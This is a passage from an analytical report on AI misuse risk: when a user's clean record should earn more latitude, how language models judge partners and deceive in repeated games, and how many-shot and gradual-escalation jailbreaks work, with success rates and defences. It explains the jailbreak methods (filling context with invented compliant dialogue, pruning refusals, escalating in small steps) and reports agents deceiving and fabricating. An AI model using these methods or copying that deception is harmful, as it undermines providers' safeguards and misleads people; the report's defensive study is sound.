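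In experiments, people learn to start small without being taught the theory. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, had pairs of strangers play a two-round game in which each player could take some tokens or give the partner three times as many. Pairs earned the most when 60% of the stakes were in the second round, and players who could choose the division moved towards that split with practice. But the theory behind the experiment also predicts that as more of the stakes move to the second round, more of the selfish players cooperate in the first, so early cooperation becomes a worse guide to later conduct.

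For a provider, starting small will probably work less well than it does for Hua and Watson's principal. In their model, bad types gain something from even a small betrayal, so a low level can tempt some of them into revealing themselves. A user who wants one dangerous thing gains nothing from minor violations. The principal also sees every betrayal, while a misuse monitor misses some.

Trial periods reveal more about ability than about intent. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study firms that place a trial order to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can carry out a large project. A supplier without the skill will probably struggle with the small order too, but a fraudster can ask an AI model for help with a spreadsheet as convincingly as anyone else. *The Confidence Game* (2026), about people delegating work to an AI agent, likewise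 treats the agent's honesty and ability as separate hidden traits.

### Weighing the record against the stakes

Let *q* be the probability that the user is adversarial, *H* the harm if an adversary gets the help, and *B* the benefit if an honest user gets it. A refusal produces neither. Granting the request therefore does more good than harm on average if

*q* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *B*,

which is the same as requiring *q* to be below *B*/(*B* + *H*). With a harm of 1,000 and a benefit of 1, the limit is just under 0.1%. The user with 20 clean requests is at 0.12%, so the expected harm is 1.23 and the expected benefit is slightly less than 1. The provider should refuse.

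But the decision is close, and two more clean requests would reverse it. The table shows how many clean requests a new account would need for different levels of harm, if it starts with a 1% probability of being adversarial.

| Harm as a multiple of benefit | Highest acceptable probability | Clean requests needed if every adversary slips 10% of the time | If one adversary in ten never slips | If no adversary ever slips |
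|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | None | None | None |
| 200 | 0.5% | 7 | 8 | No number is enough |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 22 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 88 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

If every adversary slips 10% of the time, asking 88 spreadsheet questions would qualify a stranger for help that could do a million times more harm than good. No sensible provider would accept that, and the mistake is assuming that every adversary slips. If just one adversary in ten is a perfect imitator, the probability that a user with a clean record is an adversary never falls below 0.101%, which is slightly too high even when the potential harm is 1,000 times the benefit. When the harm is only 50 times the benefit, even a new user should get the help, so a clean record changes the decision only between these two levels of harm.

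The request is also evidence about the user. If adversarial users are 50 times as likely as honest ones to make this request, it multiplies the odds that the user is adversarial by 50. For the user with 20 clean requests, the probability rises from 0.12% to 5.8%, well above the 1% for an account with no history.

*H* should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If an adversary could easily get the same answer from a library or another assistant, *H* may be small even for an alarming subject. Likewise, the benefit should include only what an honest user would lose through a refusal, since that user could also get the answer elsewhere.

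### Whether long-standing users should get more latitude

The argument for giving users with long clean records more latitude assumes that adversarial users slip up more often than honest ones, that the provider can see the slips and connect them to the right person, and that people's intentions stay much the same over time. If so, a long clean record makes bad intent less likely. The argument also assumes that it does so by enough to affect the decision, and that the gain to honest users outweighs the harm impostors could do with the extra help.

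Adversarial users are likely to slip more, because many of them want something now, and a fraudster who needs a steady supply of messages has to keep asking for them. This argument is much weaker for someone who needs a single dangerous answer, and it also weakens once users know about the policy. If 22 clean requests unlock better help, an impostor will send 22 clean requests, perhaps with a script, and the record will no longer separate the two groups. Hua and Watson's result suggests raising the limits slowly, so that waiting is a greater burden for impostors, but this also delays the benefit to honest users.

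The provider has to use its own records to see the slips, since the model's notes may omit refusals. Even a complete record only describes an account, and the person now using that account may have bought it from someone else.

Even rare changes in intent limit how much a clean record can show. Suppose that one honest account in 10,000 turns adversarial each month, because its user has a change of heart or it changes owner, and that an adversarial account passes each month's monitoring with probability 0.9. The probability that an account with a clean record is adversarial then settles at 0.1%, however long the record. That is still marginally too high for a request whose harm is 1,000 times its benefit.

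Giving users with clean records more latitude on requests in the middle range can do good, because refusals there mostly affect honest people, many of them professionals with a legitimate need. Latitude also gives these users more to lose from a ban, which strengthens deterrence. The disadvantage is that newcomers have to wait for it, though they may be just as honest.

Judging people by their records can also change what honest people ask. Morris analyses an advisor who shares the decision-maker's goals but worries about seeming biased. The advisor loses reputation by recommending what a biased advisor would, even if the recommendation proves correct, and so sometimes withholds it. If the concern for reputation is strong enough, the advice conveys no information.

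Users could face a similar problem. A nurse who wants to keep her record clean might avoid a legitimate question about overdoses. Adversarial users would then make up a larger share of those who do ask, and the question would look more suspicious. Morris also identifies two benefits of reputation: bad advisors behave better to protect theirs, and the decision-maker learns something about which advisors are good or bad. Depending on the numbers, the benefits may outweigh the harm or the reverse.

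On this argument, a provider could reasonably give long-standing users the benefit of the doubt on moderate-risk requests, as long as it relies on its own records and gives little weight to easy requests that an impostor would also have passed. The argument doesn't support giving them seriously dangerous help, because a small share of good imitators is enough to defeat it.

### Three users with two clean years

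A security professional has used an assistant honestly for two years to read logs and fix faulty code. She asks whether a newly published flaw affects her employer's servers. The potential harm is small relative to the benefit, so the assistant should help her, as it should help a new user. Next she asks for a demonstration that the flaw is exploitable, to persuade her managers to pay for repairs. This request is riskier, and her record should help. Honest people who do her kind of work often make such requests, so this one raises the odds that she means harm much less than it would for someone with no history of security work.

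If a user with a two-year clean record asks for a tool that could disable thousands of companies' systems, that record is not enough to justify providing it. She may be honest, and the refusal may harm her employer. A verified-access programme could check her identity and job, which the chat record cannot establish.

Now suppose that a patient impostor has spent two years building the same record. The provider can't tell the two apart from the record alone, so any latitude it gives the professional also goes to the impostor. Intelligence services have long faced this problem. According to the CIA's *Observations on Double Agent*, Soviet services would give up valuable information through an important double agent so that the other side would accept the agent as genuine. An impostor using an assistant gives up much less, because the ordinary help is useful in itself. The provider can limit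 the damage by capping what a record can unlock and watching for unusual use of the extra latitude.

The last user was honest for two years, then lost his job and now wants to break into his former employer's systems. His reputation was accurate until last week, and studying the old record more closely would not have revealed an intention he didn't yet have. The best evidence is in his new requests, particularly if they concern systems he no longer has a reason to touch. The provider could also give recent conduct more weight. If it counted only the last three months, it would respond faster to a change like his, but the impostor would need to behave well for only three months instead of two years.

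## How language models themselves treat a partner's history

The theory so far assumes that whoever reads a record uses it sensibly, punishing betrayal when that benefits them and updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. A provider can build its own systems to work roughly this way. But an assistant with memory also reads part of the record, because its context includes notes and old chats, and it may use them quite differently.

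Researchers test how language models treat a partner's history by having them play repeated games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a version in which each player earns 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 300 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns 100 points more whatever the other player does, so it is the best choice in a single round. But the researchers tell the models in the prompt that each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, which means 99 more rounds on average. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 100 points once, but loses 100 points in each later round if the partner defects from then on, so in theory cooperation should be easy to sustain.

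In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put agents in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, promised the group that it would take a certain action, and then chose what to do. It also rated each partner's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings went into its next prompt. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with three other ways of sustaining cooperation. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents play Avalon, a board game in which a few players secretly belong to an "evil" team that tries to sabotage the group's missions.

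| Study | Models | Length | History the models could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Seven models that anyone can download | Up to 500 rounds, three runs per setting | Everyone's moves in the last 0 to 80 rounds |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick | 10 rounds, 20 runs per setting | Trust scores and short comments on each partner |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Six models, in every possible match-up | Random, since chance decides after each round whether another follows | A regular partner's past moves, or a new partner's record with others |
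| Ellawela | GPT-5.1 | 188 games, including a series of 50 with the same five agents | Notes on each player and the agent's last three self-assessments |

These games differ from Nadia's chats. Their prompts include the payoffs and an instruction to pursue them, whereas an assistant earns no points and gets its aims from training and the provider's instructions. The partners are other models, often copies of the same one, and none seeks forbidden help. The experiments are therefore evidence of how models read a record, but not of how often a long record would lead an assistant to drop a refusal.

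### Punishment and forgiveness

Models respond to what a partner has done. Liu and colleagues tested them in the Trust Game, a related dilemma about investing money and sharing the returns. When the history was hidden, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time. When models could see the last two rounds, cooperation ranged from 29% to 98%.

However, language models don't punish or forgive consistently. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see any history. In the Trust Game, its cooperation fell from 93% with two rounds visible to 7% with 80. Chance also plays a large part. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where players gain by undercutting each other, the same model cooperated 67% of the time with 20 rounds visible, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 43 percentage points, so identical instructions must have led to very different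 outcomes.

Some groups of models recover from a bad start. Shi and colleagues had models play a Public Goods game in which each player announces how much it will contribute to a pool that benefits everyone, then decides how much to contribute. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 all broke their announcements in the first round and gave one another the lowest trust score. By the tenth round, they broke only 8% of announcements, their average trust had risen to 4.19, and their earnings had grown from 5.00 to 6.07 per round. GPT-5.2 also became more honest, breaking 97% of its announcements at first and 5% at the end. But its earnings settled at about 5, which is what each player earns when nobody contributes, because its agents were by then truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing.

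In one-off games, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout. Repeating the games produced cooperation, but it deteriorated drastically when the co-players varied. The most effective arrangements were contracts, which attach payments to particular actions, and mediators, which choose actions for players who delegate to them. In theory, all the arrangements in the study can sustain cooperation among rational players, so the differences probably come from how the models handle them. Contracts and mediators depend less on how a model interprets past behavior. A provider that enforces its rules outside the model, through filters and bans, has a similar advantage.

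### More history and more caution

Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game that Liu and colleagues tested, and stayed high in the other ten. Some declines were small, such as Mistral 7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the Trust Game. Others were large. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices with two rounds visible and in 21% with 80.

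Either the length of the prompt or its content could cause this. To find out which, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the Trust Game visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but less when they kept more of the real rounds.

The models therefore seem to follow whatever the record mostly contains. A record full of defections makes them guarded, and one full of friendly dealings, true or false, may make them less so. A persistent adversarial user writes much of their own record and would naturally fill it with friendly dealings.

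A long memory can protect the player who has it. Liu and colleagues paired two copies of Llama 4 Scout in the Trust Game, one with two rounds visible and one with 80. The copy with the short memory cooperated 32% of the time and its partner only 4%, so the shorter memory made the model more forgiving but easier to exploit. When both players have long memories, though, both may earn less. Gemma 3 12B's average earnings in this game fell from 8.59 to 5.19 per round as the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. With two rounds visible, the model had switched to cooperation to break a pattern of defection, but with 80 it was still matching its partner's defections in round 256.

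Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 rounds of the Trust Game visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it answered directly. Answering directly did not prevent the decline in every model, since GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation still fell from 91% to 2% as the history grew.

The content of the reasoning may matter more. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about future benefits, all from the Public Goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose to at least 96% in all four games. This is good when both partners cooperate, but the same habit could hurt the model if its partner keeps defecting.

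Memory may also help a group resist deception. In Ellawela's results, the evil team won 40 of 60 Avalon games when the agents remembered earlier games and 48 of 60 when they didn't. With so few games, the difference could be due to chance.

### Judging a named partner

The trust scores that Shi and colleagues collected followed promise-keeping fairly well, but a partner can keep promises and still do harm. Their clearest examples of this come from the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, though all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

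Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick nearly always ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one. Although ordering the cheap dish was cooperative, they gave one another an average trust score of 1.07. When one GPT-5.2 agent joined four Claude agents, everyone ordered the expensive dish. As the announcements became more truthful, the Claude agents' average trust in GPT-5.2 rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. The agents' ratings roughly followed the prompt, which defined a score of 5 as a partner who reliably follows through.

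This kind of trust can leave an agent worse off. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the others earned 2.62. These payoffs imply that the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in almost every round, while Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Llama's trust in them still rose from 2.08 to 3.27. The Claude agents had a deception rate of only 14%, so Llama was right that they mostly kept their word, but its trust score didn't reflect how much their orders reduced its earnings.

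Well-founded distrust did not fully protect Llama either. Among four GPT-5.2 agents with a deception rate of 79%, its average trust stayed below 2, yet its payoffs imply that it still ordered the cheap dish in about three rounds out of ten. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. Habit may partly explain Llama's choices, since it also ordered the cheap dish among copies of itself.

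In Avalon, players developed reputations even though there was little real difference between them. The five agents in Ellawela's 50-game series were all GPT-5.1 under different names. The game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's loyalty in one game did not predict their loyalty in the next, although past play might show how they behaved in each role. Even so, the two players who had received the most praise by game 20 were on 46% more teams in the remaining games than the two who had received the least. Luck in the assignment of roles may account for some of this gap. In game 35, at least one agent warned that a trusted player might be evil this time.

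The agents also wrote their notes after learning everyone's role. They called one player, Bob, straightforward 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. These descriptions may reflect hindsight more than skill at spotting a deceiver during play.

Evil players sometimes built trust before betraying it, much like the enemy in Sobel's model. At medium or high reasoning effort, they let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort. The prompt partly suggested this strategy by telling them to appear trustworthy, but the models that reasoned for longer seem to have delayed betrayal more often.

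### Penalties that a model may not connect with its conduct

The deterrence condition for bans assumes that the user weighs the gain from an attempt against the expected loss. An AI agent acting for that user may not. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this in a simulated marketplace where models write product listings and compete for buyers. Under competitive pressure, the models fabricated at rates of 63% to 80%, despite an instruction to be honest.

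The platform in this simulation can't check the listings. It sees only the complaint rate *D*, which includes complaints made by mistake. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, and the platform lowers it by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

The tolerance τ is slightly above the usual rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest seller should lose little or nothing. The number *c* sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers. In the simulation, buyers scrutinise these sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the value Yang and colleagues derive for their simulation, the penalty for a given excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with none.

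A provider that gives long-standing users more latitude and monitors them less closely may need to respond more severely to the violations it does find. Otherwise its deterrence would be weakest for the users it trusts most.

Yang and colleagues warn that a rule tuned to a perfectly rational opponent may not change the behavior of a prompt-sensitive model, which might never connect a lost sale with its own false claims. In their tests, stating the reputation rule in the prompt alone didn't produce the self-correcting reasoning they were looking for. Fabrication fell sharply when the system also added a short note each time a merchant's reputation dropped, reminding the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. A comparison with placebo notes added at the same moments indicated that the interruption alone did not explain the drop in fabrication.

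Someone who uses an agent to attack an assistant has no reason to give the agent such reminders, so the threat of a ban may have little effect on it. The provider would then have to deter the person running the agent or block the attempts directly.

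## The many-shot effect in long contexts

In Liu and colleagues' games, models tended to follow whatever the visible record mostly contained. Language models do the same outside games. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, a model will usually translate that word, even without being told to. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its context, with no further training. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the context.

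In-context learning is very useful, but it can also undermine refusals. If the examples in a prompt show an assistant answering harmful requests, a model that continues the pattern will answer another one. A handful of examples is rarely enough to make a well-trained model do this. At the start of 2023, a typical context held about 4,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A year later some held a million, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), so there was room for hundreds of examples.

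In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when someone fills a long context with examples. A model trained to follow instructions, but not to refuse harmful ones, wrote the example questions and answers, and the researchers presented them to the target model as if they were earlier dialogue. They worked mainly with Claude 2.0 and tested requests for violent, deceptive and otherwise forbidden content, questionnaires about malevolent personality traits, and innocent questions paired with insulting answers in the examples.

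The method never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers to the forbidden requests was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questionnaires, and found that about 128 examples were enough for these models to adopt the harmful answers.

The examples had to be varied, but they did not have to match the final request. Examples only about discrimination did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception. A mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as a mix that included it.

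### The power law

The effect grew predictably. Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which is 0 if the model is certain to give that answer and rises as the answer becomes less likely. With *n* examples in the context, its average was

*Cn*^(−α) + *K*.

*C* sets the starting point, α sets how quickly additional examples take effect, and *K* is a floor that remains however many examples there are. When *K* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and α is its downward slope.

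Suppose *K* is 0, *C* is 8 and α is one half, so the negative log-probability is 8 divided by the square root of *n*. The second column of the table shows the resulting probability of a harmful answer. The other two columns show how that probability would change if training doubled the starting point or halved the slope.

| Examples in context | Original model, 8/√*n* | Starting point doubled, 16/√*n* | Slope halved, 8/*n*^¼ |
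|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

An attacker can undo a doubling of the starting point by using four times as many examples, even though the doubling looks impressive at four examples. Halving the slope is much more durable, because the attacker would then need 65,536 examples instead of 256 to get back to 61%.

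The invented case is simplified, because the researchers' curves show the probability of specific written answers, and any one wording of a long answer is extremely unlikely. The law therefore describes how fast a model moves towards compliance, but it isn't enough to calculate the share of requests the model will answer harmfully.

Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, so preventing the attack could impair that learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them to reach a given chance of a harmful answer.

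### Why training mostly moved the starting point

Anil and colleagues measured how the usual stages of safety training affected the law. The starting point rose, so a model asked directly became less likely to give a harmful answer, but the slope stayed about the same. They then trained models specifically to respond well to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. Again only the starting point changed, and Anthropic wrote that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

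Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose an explanation based on Bayes' rule. On their account, a model acts as if it were estimating which kind of text it is continuing, and each example changes the odds. Suppose the odds that the text shows a harmful assistant start at one to a million, and each harmful example doubles them. After 20 examples the odds are about even. If safety training makes the starting odds a thousand times lower but each example still doubles them, the attacker needs only about ten more examples to reach even odds.

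This matches what Arora and colleagues found when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training. Training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still restored the behaviour. Across seven instruction-trained models, their Bayesian formula fitted the data about as well as the power law did, though they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The choice of formula matters for defence because, under the power law, making harmful behaviour less likely at the start multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, while under the Bayesian law it only adds to that number.

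The change also appears in models' internal representations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded how two small models represented the same harmful request as harmful examples were added to the prompt. After one example, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily with more examples, and after 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a temporary equivalent of training the model on the harmful examples, though their mathematical argument relies on an approximation.

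Later work showed that training can flatten the slope after all. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing many harmful examples followed by a proper reply. The slope became much flatter on all four test sets and often disappeared. With the longest prompts they tested, up to 48 examples, the trained model almost never gave an inappropriate answer. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before the training.

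Ackerman and Panickssery's training prompts contained 8 to 65 examples, compared with at most 10 in the 2024 experiments, which may explain the better result. But they tested one small model with short prompts. They project that, on one test set, the trained model would begin to fail again at around 256 examples.

### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A provider can also change the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried this on requests involving deception, with 205 harmful examples in the context. Placing warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, but adding examples of refusals at the start hardly helped. Chen and colleagues later tested a single refusal in different positions, on Llama 3.1 8B with 32 harmful examples.

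| Study | Addition to the prompt | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Refusals at the start | 61% | 54% |
| Anil and colleagues | Warnings at the start and end | 61% | 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | One refusal at the start | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | One refusal in the middle | 63.5% | 42.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | One refusal at the end | 63.5% | 4.2% |

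The position of text in the context seems to matter more than its quantity. The text nearest the model's reply had by far the greatest effect, and a provider can always put its own text there. The single refusal had little effect on ordinary use. On one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it raised Llama's refusal rate only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how their warnings affected honest requests.

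Another defence removes any markers inside a user's message that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so that invented dialogue looks less like a real conversation. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, this eliminated the jailbreaks on three of the four test sets, even without extra training.

### Results for newer models

Newer commercial models resist the method better than Claude 2.0 did. With 32 examples, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. The exact values may be unreliable, because the paper gives two rates for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B at 32 examples, 39.5% and 22.0%. Commercial services may also run filters around the model, so a low rate doesn't prove that the model itself has become harder to sway.

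The evidence for 2026 models is less direct. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with six kinds of fixed template, one of which placed a few examples before the request. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded far more often. Because the example-based template used only a few examples, these figures give little indication of how well attacks with hundreds would work.

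OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", but gives no success rate for prompts filled with examples. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported automated audits in which another model probed the target in conversations that usually lasted 32 turns. Some were extended to 100 turns, which revealed little additional concerning behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about the effect of length alone, but the auditors were not trying to fill the context with examples of compliance.

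Context length may itself affect whether an attack succeeds. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled the contexts of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of material. The attacks' success rate depended mainly on context length and much less on the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless filler text.

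The success rate typically peaked early, fell as the context grew, and rose again near the maximum length. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple power law, but Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers, while the 2024 law describes log-probabilities. Most of their prompts also opened with an instruction that encouraged misconduct. When the opening instruction told the models to behave safely, they mostly resisted until the context was nearly full.

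### From many examples to a long relationship

These results might apply to an assistant with memory. Examples in the context change a model's behavior, and memory adds past exchanges to the context, so a long history could act as many examples. If Nadia has ten exchanges a day, she accumulates 3,650 in a year. At roughly 270 tokens each, about the length of Anil and colleagues' examples, they would barely fit into a context of a million tokens.

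It is well established that examples change a model's behavior, but the size of the change varies enormously between models. Nobody has published a curve showing how the effect changes with the number of examples for the strongest current models. A provider may also cancel much of the effect by placing a warning after the history.

Whether memory supplies examples depends on its form. A saved note that Nadia trains bank staff isn't an example of an assistant answering a forbidden request. The note may make the model more trusting, but that would be a different mechanism, and the many-shot experiments provide no evidence for it. A search of old chats can bring back exchanges, though usually only a few at a time. Only exchanges that reach the context can act as examples, so in the invented case above, four retrieved examples give a 2% chance of a harmful answer whether the archive contains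 ten exchanges or ten thousand.

A single very long session is closer to the experiments, because earlier exchanges stay in the context word for word until the system condenses them. An agent that works with the same person for days in one session is therefore more exposed to this effect than a chat assistant that starts a new session each day with a page of notes.

The history must also contain the right kind of example, which is a bigger obstacle for Nadia. To collect 256 real cases of the model helping with fraud, she would have to jailbreak it 256 times. If 1% of attempts succeed, that would take about 25,600 attempts, and her history would contain 99 refusals for every success. Anil and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the examples. They note that developers who send text directly to the model can insert invented dialogue, but users of ChatGPT and Claude's own app can't.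 Someone with developer access doesn't need a long relationship with the model, because they can invent a year's history in an afternoon.

Old refusals did little to protect the model in the experiments, but the harmful examples there far outnumbered them or came after them. On the Bayesian account, each refusal should count against the harmful pattern about as much as each success counts for it, so a history made up almost entirely of refusals should make the model more likely to refuse. However, Nadia could delete the chats in which the model refused, which would leave a history with a higher proportion of successes.

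A history of good conduct may not help much either, even though a history of bad conduct may make a model behave worse. In models that Anil and colleagues had specially trained, examples of proper answers no longer made proper answers more likely, but harmful examples still had their effect.

Kim and colleagues' findings raise the possibility that a long history weakens refusals even when its content is innocent. If so, the problem would affect every long-standing user, and a provider could not solve it by screening memories for forbidden content. But their evidence comes from downloadable models, mostly tested with a bad instruction at the top of the prompt, where a commercial assistant normally has the provider's own rules.

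The argument is more plausible if the user can build the history without an outright jailbreak. Over a year, Nadia could make hundreds of borderline requests on varied subjects, and the model might reasonably grant most of them. The record would then be full of genuine examples of compliance. The 2024 result on varied examples suggests that such a record could affect how the model answers an unrelated request, but those examples showed plainly harmful answers. Hundreds of mild answers might only teach the model to keep granting mild requests.

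## Gradual escalation within one conversation

Users who can't insert invented dialogue into the context can still shape it by talking to the model. In gradual escalation, a user starts with requests the model will grant and moves in small steps towards one it would refuse if asked directly. Researchers call a message and its reply a turn, and they call a jailbreak that uses several turns a multi-turn jailbreak.

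A longer conversation gives an attacker accumulated context, feedback and more attempts. Suppose Nadia has sent nine messages about fraud training. The model's context now holds nine exchanges, which may affect how it interprets her tenth message. She has also learned which requests it granted or refused, so she can word the next one accordingly. And she has had nine chances for the model to make a mistake, which would improve her odds even if she had learned nothing and the model had kept nothing from the earlier exchanges.

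Opening a new chat with memory off removes only the context. The user keeps what she has learned and can keep trying. If escalation works mainly through context, a provider could protect the model by keeping conversations short or training it on long ones. But if it works mainly through feedback and repeated attempts, starting a new chat would do little to stop her, and the provider would have to limit or detect the attempts.

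### Human testers in 2024

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, through a chat window. A tester had 30 minutes for each of the 240 harmful requests. If an attempt only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected it, another tester started from scratch, up to a limit of three testers per request. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to confirm each success.

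The testers succeeded on 75.4% of requests against one defence, while the best of six automated attacks succeeded on 5.8%. They succeeded on 70.4% against Cygnet, a closed-source defence whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. The gap was smaller for a third defence, where the testers succeeded on 87.9% of requests and at least one automated attack worked on 68.3%. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The researchers released 537 successful conversations, which contain about five user messages each.

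These results showed that defences tested only against automated single messages could be much weaker than they looked, but not why. The testers had longer conversations than the automated attacks, but they were also experienced, imaginative people, and up to three of them could try each request. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets of figures. The defended model is also very weak by the standards of 2026.

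### Escalation compared with plain repetition

A better test keeps the length of the conversation roughly constant and varies the attacker's approach. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four models in *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn methods. Across three conditions, the attacker asked once directly, repeated the refused request with minor rewording, or used Foot-in-the-Door, an automated method that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones.

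| Model | Direct request | Repetition | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Escalation helped the attacker a great deal, whereas repeating the request with minor rewording barely helped. This is the strongest evidence that escalation's advantage doesn't come only from extra attempts. However, minor rewording is a weak strategy, and an attacker who wrote cleverer single messages might have gained more from the same number of attempts.

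The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the model that decides whether a reply is harmful. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o with its own judge and found a success rate of 86.8%. When they required three judges to agree, the rate fell to 17.6%. If the judge in the comparison above was similarly lenient, the true advantage of escalation could be much smaller.

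In another experiment, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the questions that came before the forbidden one. The questions became steadily more malicious, stayed mild, or came in random order. Order seems to matter for some models and not for others. On Llama 3, the success rate was 82% with escalating questions, 46% with mild ones and 48% with random order. On Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 72%, 48% and 66%. On two Vicuna models, mild questions worked exactly as well as escalating ones, and on Mistral, random order worked exactly as well as escalating order. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests per condition, so the six-point gap between escalating and random order on Gemma may be only three requests.

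In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 10,389 conversations of two to six turns in which every user message is fixed in advance, whatever the model replies. These conversations succeeded more often than single-message jailbreaks that another program wrote for the same harmful aims, and the difference grew with the number of turns. The researchers looked most closely at categories that single messages rarely broke, where six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8%.

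Nobody adapts to the replies during the test, but part of the difference may still come from earlier attempts and feedback rather than from context. Before the test, Song and colleagues had generated candidate conversations, tried them on several models, kept the ones that worked and trained the generator on those. The single messages apparently went through no such selection.

### How budgets and judges change the results

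Many published comparisons give the multi-turn attack more chances to succeed than the single-turn attack. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success on 86% of requests over five turns, against 35% for a single turn. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain the whole gain. They probably explain somewhat less, since requests vary in difficulty.

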